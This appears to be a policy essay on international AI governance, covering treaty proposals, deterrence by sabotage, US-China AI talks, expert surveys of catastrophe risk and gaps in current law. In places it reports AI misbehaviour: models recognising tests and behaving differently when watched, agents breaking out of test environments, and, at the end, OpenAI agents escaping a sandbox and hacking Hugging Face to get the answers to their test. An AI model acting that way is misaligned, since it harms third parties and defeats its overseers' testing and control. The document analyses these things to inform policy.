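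Export controls could instead help bring about an agreement. Under O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" plan, member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and withhold essential inputs from non-members. Access to chips would be a reason to join, but only for countries that can't make good ones themselves. Bessent noted that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chip industry. He thinks that industry is probably many years behind. The offer will become less attractive as China catches up.

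### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes another substitute for a treaty. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect governments to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and harm everyone. The sabotage could start with hacking and escalate to bombing. They expect this threat to deter every country from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the theory that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

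The attraction is that this requires no signature and very little trust. Each government only has to fear what the other might do.

But the nuclear comparison is loose. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that nobody could miss. Under this proposal, a government has to act before its rival builds superintelligence, without knowing how close the rival is. It could act too late to prevent superintelligence, or so early that it may have attacked a nuclear-armed country for developing ordinary AI. The Trump administration has made it harder to distinguish superintelligence from other AI by using "super intelligence" as its name for AI in general.

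The damage might not last, either. Iran soon replaced the thousand or so centrifuges that Stuxnet wrecked.

Deterrence theory can also support the opposite threat. Baum and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate against attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. A government would struggle to follow both proposals, because Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on data centres being open to attack, while Baum's group wants to deter such attacks.

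Sabotage makes more sense as a way to enforce a limit than as a replacement for one. To avoid provoking an attack, a government has to know what would provoke one, and it can show that it has stayed within the limit only by allowing inspections. Two sides that have agreed on these terms have already negotiated much of a treaty. MIRI's draft treaty includes the threat of sabotage as a last resort.

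### What nuclear history can teach

Hatz finds that the nuclear comparison can be useful even though the technologies are very different. Researchers borrow theories of rivalry from the nuclear case, learn from its failures, and cite it when they want a hearing for radical ideas, but none of this shows that an AI treaty would work.

In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and held a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the years after the war as a rare period in which great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. But according to Boudreaux and colleagues, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A Chinese negotiator could raise the same objection to a freeze on AI that left the United States with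 more chips and better models.

Boudreaux and colleagues contrast this failure with the NPT, which they say became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what stability would mean. This agrees with the payoff tables, in which two rivals can cooperate once both believe in the danger.

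After Hiroshima, everyone knew what an atomic bomb could do. Several of the researchers Hatz reviews point out that there is no such consensus about AI's risks. The 2026 break-outs alarmed governments, but they were not comparable to the destruction of a city.

Nuclear history is a more useful guide to smaller steps. Ding studied American attempts to cooperate with Russia and China on nuclear safety, some of which failed. When the technology was complex, the countries involved had to work closely on technical details and trust each other a lot, because each risked exposing sensitive information. The same problem could arise if the United States and China tried to share methods of testing AI, since a good test of an AI's hacking ability may reveal how to hack.

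Zaidi and Dafoe warn that all these lessons come from a single history, the Cold War, which nobody can rerun to find out which decisions mattered.

### The ozone and biological weapons treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most successful precedent. Every member of the United Nations has joined it. A few large companies made most of the chemicals, and they could sell substitutes. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Members started with partial cuts and deepened them as the science improved.

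Some cheating occurred under the Montreal Protocol, but scientists could detect the emissions in the air. In 2018 researchers reported unexpected emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows the risk of banning a whole class of weapons without providing for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

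The Soviet Union gained little from this, because its rivals could still deter it with nuclear weapons. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because he thought the country did not need them. By contrast, governments value AI highly, and a country that secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it might gain an advantage that nothing could offset.

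Like the market for ozone-destroying chemicals, the market for frontier AI has few producers, and the largest have said they would accept a slower pace if others did. Specialised AI could replace general models for some purposes, though it is a much poorer substitute than the new refrigerants were for the old ones. But a secret training run, unlike secret production of those chemicals, leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so an AI treaty without a good way to catch cheats would probably be violated, as the Biological Weapons Convention was.

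### What governments have put in writing

Only one international treaty is dedicated to AI in general. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, in *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, count 44 signatory states by December 2025. Their total appears to include the 27 EU members, which signed as a bloc. The United States signed under President Biden, while China took no part.

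Signing the convention does not make it binding. It enters into force only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, and no signatory ratified it in its first year.

Parties to the convention must make sure that uses of AI respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The rules apply fully to public authorities, but each government may choose other measures for private companies. The convention excludes national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly leaves out research and development. An AI system that escaped during testing at a private laboratory could therefore fall largely outside the convention.

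All the other agreements below are political statements with no legal force.

| Agreement | Who backed it |
|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the United States but not China |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain |
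| New Delhi summit declaration, February 2026 | Dozens of countries, including the United States and China |
| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September 2026 | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the head of the European Commission, but not the United States or China |
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China |

The summits focused less on catastrophic risk as they grew. At Bletchley Park in England, governments recognised that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and commissioned an international scientific report. In Seoul, they agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, and 16 companies separately promised to publish safety frameworks. In Paris, the hosts emphasised investment and access, and the US vice-president, JD Vance, said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI.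 The New Delhi declaration listed voluntary initiatives, many of them about spreading AI's benefits.

The United States and China both signed the first and last of these summit texts, but they agreed to much less in the last. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that governments are getting closer to a treaty.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted much of this. It expected overlapping institutions instead of a single treaty, because the problems vary and formal negotiations on many issues would be impossible for years. Overlapping bodies can start work sooner, and small groups can agree to more than the whole world would. But a government that dislikes one body can turn to another, which is a serious weakness if a single uncontrolled developer could cause a catastrophe.

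### The United Nations in September 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can give governments orders. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

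The panel's warnings became much more urgent after AI agents hacked Hugging Face. On 21 September 2026, the panel said that present safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

On the same day, Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and convene governments when models cross a threshold of ability. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, but they made no specific commitments, and the countries with the most advanced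 developers did not sign.

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's general debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked the Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. That day Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

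The Security Council can impose binding obligations on every country, but only if none of its five permanent members objects. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". As long as that is American policy, the council cannot adopt a limit.

Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, wants every country to license AI companies and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. This would not need American or Chinese consent. It could influence a company that earns much of its revenue abroad, but it would not stop a government laboratory or a model that its developer uses only internally.

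### The talks between the United States and China

The two countries did reach some agreement that week, and each government published a list of results after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) says the two sides will hold an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American account, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, is much the same but adds that both sides will call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list calls it AI.

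Neither list contains a limit. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese model copied itself onto American servers, Beijing could warn Washington through the channel, but nothing published so far requires it to.

The channel is still a sensible place to start. Ebner and colleagues surveyed and interviewed experts on AI diplomacy and found that cooperation was most feasible in areas such as incident reporting, where governments can avoid revealing sensitive technical details. The channel also resembles the early steps that Scher and colleagues recommend before any negotiation over limits.

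On 10 November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

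The two presidents still disagreed when they met on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. China is behind in AI, so it has less to lose from a general slowdown than the leading country does. Xi may still be sincere, but this is a reason to ask what limits China would accept on its own developers.

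The best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting was an understanding about military AI. Bessent described it to CNBC the next day, saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, but in the same interview he said the agreement covered only major military operations. Neither side has explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

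Biden and Xi had made a similar statement in 2024 about decisions to use nuclear weapons. If the two armed forces follow the new understanding, it could reduce the danger of an accidental war. But it would not affect how OpenAI or DeepSeek trains its next model, and most loss-of-control scenarios begin in training. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the public says about limits

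Voters seem more willing than their governments to slow AI down. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. They chose keeping the rules by 80% to 9%. But 79% of them also said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. When Gallup asked about rules, it did not say whether those countries would slow down too.

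Support remains high when pollsters ask about superintelligence. In a survey of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, another campaign group, in January 2025, and 60% favoured a ban on developing AI "smarter than humans".

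Both groups campaign for restrictions, and few people would choose an option that implies building something unsafe. The answers show many voters would welcome a limit in principle, but they are weaker evidence that Americans would accept one if they thought China was cheating.

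## How likely catastrophe is and how much weight the estimates can bear

Most voters have little basis for judging how likely an AI catastrophe is, so several research groups have surveyed people who know more about AI or forecasting. The typical answer ranges from about 0.4% in one group of respondents to 25% in another, partly because the surveys asked about different events.

### What the surveys measured

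In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences or journals (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). They asked some of the researchers how likely advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures. A government that trusted every respondent equally would use the mean in its cost-benefit calculations, and would value a safety policy about three times as highly as it would if it used the median.

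Other respondents answered a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI. Their estimates should have been lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, but their median was 10%, compared with 5% for the broad question. The two groups differed less than their medians did, with 47% of people answering at least 10% on the broad question and 51% on the narrow one. Because people tend to choose round numbers, that small difference was enough to double the median.

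Many of the researchers worried about catastrophe without expecting it. When asked about AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, 68% thought a good outcome was more likely than a bad one. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but only 35% said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic, while 39% said faster progress would.

Two surveys from 2022 are easy to confuse. The first, an earlier version of the survey by Grace and colleagues, had 738 participants. Commentators later repeated that half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction from uncontrolled AI, but only 162 had answered that question. In the second, by other researchers, 36% of 327 computational linguists thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Calling a catastrophe plausible does not assign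 it a probability, and people might survive a nuclear war. The linguists' answers are therefore much weaker evidence about extinction than the first survey's, which matters because Druzin and colleagues base their legal case on expert alarm.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, held a forecasting tournament from June to October 2022 for experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives higher headline figures, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, because they cover extinction from every cause, including nuclear war and pandemics.

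The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, within a five-year period. That threshold is well short of extinction. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert gives a 2% chance of this happening by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median rises to 10%.

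Experts and superforecasters may doubt that AI will cause extinction, but they thought a much smaller disaster more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. California's SB 53 covers disasters of this kind, since its threshold for catastrophic risk is a similar number of deaths or a much smaller amount of damage.

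The highest estimates come from people who work on the problem. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

| Survey | Who answered | Event | Median |
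|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
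| Expert panel, 2026 | AI experts | AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 62% |
| Summit on existential risk, 2026 | 59 safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

Only the tournament produced a separate estimate for extinction. Its experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20% and of extinction at 6%, so they expected people to survive most catastrophes. The panel's 10% therefore implies a probability of extinction below 10%. However, the panel's question leaves out a bloodless takeover in which people permanently lose control of their future, which would also be an existential catastrophe.

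### Who answers and how researchers ask

In 2023, 15% of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part in their survey, which is an ordinary rate for a large survey of experts. The researchers paid participants and checked whether people worried about AI had been more likely to respond, and they found no large bias. Campaigners therefore probably did not dominate the sample. However, only about one respondent in ten had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, and most of the estimates came from people who had given the subject little thought.

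The experts who stayed in the tournament may have been unusually open to the idea of catastrophe. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another reader noted that 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated extinction as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

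Self-selection can strongly skew estimates of the risk, as an audience at Harvard University shows. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who came to hear Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. Their median estimate was about 50% when they arrived and about 70% an hour later. AI researchers had given a median of 5% on a similar question, although the Harvard question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

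Wording can matter even more than the choice of respondents. In a test connected with the tournament, college graduates who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%, or 1 in 20. Others saw examples of very unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million. Because both the format and the examples were new, the test cannot separate their effects. A staff member at the institute thought experts would be less easily swayed, since most had already formed views. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times smaller would still matter a great deal.

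The wording of a question can change AI researchers' forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the dates should be close. But the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. If wording can move a forecast by almost 70 years, the difference between a 5% and a 10% chance of extinction means very little.

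### Why 241 language models are not 241 more experts

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the researchers' broad question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% among the human researchers. In 88% of answers, the models named loss of control as the most likely cause.

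This agreement is not independent evidence, because developers train language models on much the same text, which may include the surveys themselves, and then adjust how the models answer. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Treating the models' estimates as additional evidence would therefore count some of the human estimates twice. Kauk did find that more expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. The estimates of more capable models might reflect some insight into their own abilities, but they might equally reflect training on more writing about AI risk. People who ask a chatbot about extinction may come away believing in a consensus that experts do not share.

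### How good the forecasters have been

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction, but the dates for some of the tournament's shorter-term forecasts have now passed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores 38 of the 172 questions. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. They had forecast when AI would reach a gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school-age mathematicians. It did so in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

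Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but the real price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured only a small fraction of what either group had predicted. Because forecasters don't consistently underestimate new technology, no general correction would fix their estimates.

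The best short-range forecasters disagree about extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on 38 short-range questions and their views on long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend. The median forecast of the whole crowd did better than most individuals, which is some reason to prefer a survey's median to any one researcher's estimate, including Evan Hubinger's 10%.

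The errors about AI still matter because, if progress continues to outrun expectations, the panel's higher estimates, which assume rapid progress, become more appropriate than its lower ones. But someone who is wrong about how quickly AI will improve can still be right that people will keep control of it.

Forecasts also include a guess about what governments will do. Some panellists thought smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A forecast may be low partly because forecasters expected regulation, so legislators who cite it as a reason to do nothing may make the risk higher than forecast.

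### Why experts disagree

Discussion has not brought the estimates together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that tournament participants spent four months trying to persuade one another, with rewards for doing it well, but neither side moved the other much.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined the beliefs behind experts' risk estimates. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with a series of statements, but did not ask for probabilities. The answers formed two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can turn off if it misbehaves. Others expect advanced AI to act as an agent and develop a drive for self-preservation. About 35% agreed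 that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge.

The least worried experts also knew least about the arguments. Around 63% of the whole sample had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal makes self-preservation useful. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain such concepts better. But concern could also lead to familiarity, because people who find an argument convincing are more likely to keep reading about it. The Harvard event offers some support for both explanations. Of the 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

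Field's percentages are rough because only 10% of the people contacted replied, and about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. The division between tools and agents is still useful because it suggests that experts disagree mainly about how AI systems will behave. Experiments can provide evidence on that, whereas another poll would mostly collect the same opinions.

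### Evidence other than opinion

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, is the broadest review of such evidence. Published in February, it concluded that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a loss of control. It also found that models were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without supervision, and that it had become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. A model that can do this might behave well only while its developer is watching.

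The report supports the mechanism behind the warnings more than any particular probability of catastrophe. If models can recognise tests, a good test result is weaker evidence of safety, but it does not follow that the models are hiding dangerous plans. The report's judgement about existing systems is also dated, because AI agents broke out of test environments a few months later, although people were able to stop them.

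METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the conclusion.

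This is evidence for one step in the argument for an intelligence explosion, since AI is now speeding up the development of AI. Later steps remain uncertain. The acceleration could fade, and deciding which research is worth doing is harder than completing a task with a clear goal. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, the median respondent saw roughly an even chance that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, which is a far larger speedup than a doubling.

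Faster progress mainly reduces the time available to find out whether an AI system would turn against people. It is not by itself evidence that one would or would not. The shorter time matters most for laws that rely on gradual learning, because regulators who plan to study incident reports for several years may be studying models that companies replaced long ago.

### How much evidence a law needs

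Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability hides how much evidence lies behind it, which is what policymakers most need to know. Suppose we can see three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. We would know that one face in six has a star and two in six do not, but nothing about the other three. Someone who had to name a probability of rolling a star might still say 1 in 3, because one of the three visible faces has a star.

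The same method can describe an expert's view of AI. Let C be the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen, N the strength of the evidence that it will not, and I the remaining ignorance, so that the three add up to 1. Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

An expert who assigns 0.25 to evidence for catastrophe (C), 0.75 to evidence against it (N) and 0 to ignorance (I) would report a 25% risk. So would one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996. The first has strong evidence that there will probably be no catastrophe, while the second has almost no evidence either way and cannot rule one out. Lohn thinks that ignorance dominates for AI, so officials should ask experts separately how strong the evidence is on each side. Separate answers fit the law better than a single number, because the Seabed Disputes Chamber's standard of "plausible indications"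 depends on what the evidence leaves open and can be met when nobody has a reliable probability.

Governments already regulate other dangers on very different kinds of evidence. In the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration laboratory and animal data before testing a new drug on people. The agency can block the trial if the risk to participants is unreasonable or if the company has not supplied enough information to assess that risk. Before selling the drug, the company must show in controlled trials that it is safe and effective. The agency can therefore refuse a drug for lack of evidence, without proving that it is harmful.

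American regulators licensed nuclear power plants for years before anyone had a credible estimate of how often one would fail. They understood how an accident could happen, so they required safeguards such as backup cooling and strong containment buildings. The first thorough estimate, the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, combined the failure rates of individual parts into a probability that the core would melt. Reviewers found that it greatly understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Two months later a core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Plants needed a licence throughout the dispute over the probability.

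Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by counting past impacts. The French researcher Jean-Marc Salotti used craters on the moon to estimate in 2022 that the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century is about 1 in 300 million. Governments still pay astronomers to search for dangerous objects, including much smaller ones that could destroy a city. An international network issues a formal warning when an object more than 10 metres across has over a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. In early 2025 the estimated chance of an asteroid called 2024 YR4 hitting the Earth rose past that threshold to about 3%, before further observations lowered it almost to zero.

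| Danger | Evidence that is enough | What governments do | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | Missing safety data | Block trials or sales until the company supplies the data | A licence for frontier models |
| Nuclear plants | A well-understood way for an accident to happen | Require safeguards before the plant operates | Compulsory security and control measures |
| Asteroids, search | A tiny but measurable probability | Pay for telescopes | Testing, research and incident reports |
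| Asteroids, warning | More than a 1% chance of impact | Warn the public and plan a response | Thresholds of ability that trigger stricter rules |

Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is more than a million times Salotti's figure for asteroids. But the AI estimate is less reliable than this comparison suggests, because it rests on judgement rather than physical evidence such as craters, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say it has no sound basis. Still, governments do not require a sound probability before they regulate drugs or reactors, so the lack of one cannot be a general objection to regulating AI. The evidence they require depends on how much the rule costs and whether a company can do anything to satisfy it.

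By that standard, the disputed range of estimates is enough to justify testing, incident reports and access for independent evaluators. These measures are relatively cheap, would help with the smaller disasters that most forecasters expect, and would produce the missing evidence. For example, a regulator entitled to see what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment could judge the acceleration for itself without publishing anything useful to competitors.

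Drug approval is a weaker precedent for licensing AI. The Food and Drug Administration knows which trials to ask for, but no one has an equivalent test for loss of control, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An AI regulator might have to refuse every application or approve models on weak evidence. The nuclear approach is more promising for now, because a government can require secure containment and a working means of shutdown without first agreeing on the probability of disaster.

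The estimates vary too widely to show whether AI development should be halted for decades. Under the rough test based on Charles Jones's figures, a halt must remove about half a percentage point of extinction risk for each year it lasts. If the superforecasters are right, the total risk is smaller than that, and even a one-year halt fails the test. If the safety leaders' 25% is right and refers mostly to extinction, a 20-year halt passes if it removes at least two fifths of the danger. A government considering such a halt would have to decide which group to believe, and neither group's forecasting record helps much.

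## Whether present rules would stop a dangerous model

A government could accept even the highest of these estimates and still see no need for a new law if present rules would stop a dangerous model. Druzin and colleagues think present rules would not, because legislators wrote them for ordinary harms and ignored existential risk.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mentions models that train other models in its preamble, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, but its articles refer more generally to systemic risk. In July 2025, China and the EU were still the only jurisdictions that required reports of incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

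Legislators soon caught up. The EU's code of practice listed loss of control among its four main risks that same month. California's SB 53, which covers models that evade their developer's control, followed in September, and New York and Illinois have since copied its definition of a critical safety incident. When the European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in August 2026, its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, mentioned the risk of "AI acting outside human control".

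These rules treat extinction as the extreme case of a broader category, such as events that cause more than 50 deaths in California's law. That is probably enough, because a developer who kept every model under control would prevent the main way AI could cause extinction, whether or not the law used the word. The more serious doubt is whether the rules would make developers keep their models under control.

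### Five questions for each set of rules

| Question | European Union | California and New York | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the rules name loss of control or catastrophe? | Yes, in the code of practice | Yes | No. Export controls protect national security, and the test for "covered" models measures hacking ability |
| Do they apply during training and internal use? | Yes, if the company goes on to sell the model in the EU. Lawyers disagree about models that never leave the company | Partly. Large developers must plan for the risk from internal use and send the state summaries of it | Only through export controls, which can cover foreign staff |
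| Is there a level of risk that nobody may exceed? | Each company sets its own and must justify it to the AI Office | No. Each company sets its own thresholds | None that the government has published |
| Can an official order a stop? | The Commission can take a model off the EU market but has no express power to halt training | Not without going to court | The Commerce Department can block foreigners' access |
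| Do the rules reach foreign developers? | Yes, if they sell in the EU | Yes in principle, though a state has little hold on a company that does no business there | Hardly, except by limiting the chips they can buy |

The EU comes closest to setting a real limit on risk. Its code, which Pistillo quotes, requires signatories to "only proceed with the development" or use of a model if they find the risk acceptable. But the company makes that judgment first, and the AI Office then has to show that it was wrong. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, set the acceptable level of risk themselves.

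In the United States, some state governments receive information about catastrophic risk from AI, but only the federal government can act on it quickly. California gets confidential summaries of the risk from companies' internal use of their models, but it can't stop a company from using a model. The Commerce Department can cut off access to a model, but no law requires that it regularly receive such summaries. Some state laws also restrict officials from passing this information on, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

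China, the other major home of frontier developers, has a similar gap. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt development that stays inside a company. The Council of Europe's convention mostly leaves out research and development, so it would not fill this gap.

Countries without frontier developers have made many AI rules, but few are binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents in the EU and nineteen other such jurisdictions, including Kenya and Nigeria. Sixteen of the twenty have provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of them obliges a developer to evaluate its model.

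The prohibitions in the sample concern what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so officials usually have to wait for someone to cause harm before they can act. Almost none of the bodies that test models can act on what they find. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one strict licence would matter more than ten guidelines, but this doesn't affect the finding that no rules outside the EU require anyone to evaluate models.

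These countries may still get some protection from European law. Schwab and colleagues report that some scholars expect the EU's safety measures to become a worldwide standard, because adapting a model to each market is expensive. Other scholars point out that much of compliance is documentation, which a company can supply in Europe and omit elsewhere. The first view is more convincing for containment, because securing a laboratory to satisfy European regulators also protects people outside Europe.

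### What the law did about the Hugging Face break-in

The first serious test of the rules came in July 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI had been measuring how well two of its models, one of them unreleased, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to OpenAI's test.

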